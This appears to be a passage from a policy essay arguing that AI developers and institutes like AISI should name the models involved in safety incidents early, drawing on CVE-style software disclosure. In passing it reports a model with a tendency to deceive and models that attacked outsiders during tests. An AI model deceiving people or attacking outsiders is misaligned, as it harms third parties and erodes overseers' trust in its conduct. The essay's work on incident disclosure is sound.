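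People who report software security flaws routinely name the product. The public CVE catalogue gives each known flaw a number and lists the affected product, usually with the versions. An entry is not an accusation, and large, careful companies have thousands of them. Researchers usually give the maker time to repair a flaw before they publish the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days. Since 2025, it has also announced the affected company and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, but withheld the technical details.

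That order would suit AI incidents well because it warns users early without helping attackers. But a developer can often fix a software flaw with a small update, whereas a tendency to deceive may remain until the developer trains a new model. In that case, a 90-day wait for a repair makes less sense.

### Options between full publication and silence

Postponing the name gives a developer time to check which model was responsible and to notify victims. AISI needed only a week for this in July. Waiting 90 days from its alert would have withheld Mythos 5's name until 26 October. Anthropic was comparing the model with its successor by early September, so the warning would have come too late for many of its users. A short delay with a fixed end is easier to defend than one that lasts until the investigation ends.

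Ezell and colleagues propose a framework that is closer to naming the model together with its configuration. AISI's disclosure came close to this. It named the two models and described how the institute had set up the test, so an operator could tell how far the test resembled their own use.

California, New York and Illinois chose confidential reports with anonymised summaries. This protects companies best and may encourage them to tell officials more. But anonymising the summaries removes the comparisons that made this summer's disclosures useful. Readers could learn from a summary that models had attacked outsiders during tests, but not that one model did so far more often than its successor, or that its developer regretted how it had trained the model. Officials could make those comparisons if developers gave them the models' names, but the forms don't require this.

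Investigators can also get more access than the public. Järviniemi and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could read the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive information removed. This is a sensible way to protect victims and methods, and it works just as well when the public knows the model's name.

For models that customers can use, it is probably best to publish the name, version, configuration and number of runs in the first report, and to hold back technical details until the people affected are safe. The names of internal models would mean nothing to the public, so a developer could instead give each one a permanent label and use it in every later report. OpenAI has said that its prototype was never meant for release, but has not said whether any later product shares its training. With a label, OpenAI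 could answer that question without revealing anything else about the model.
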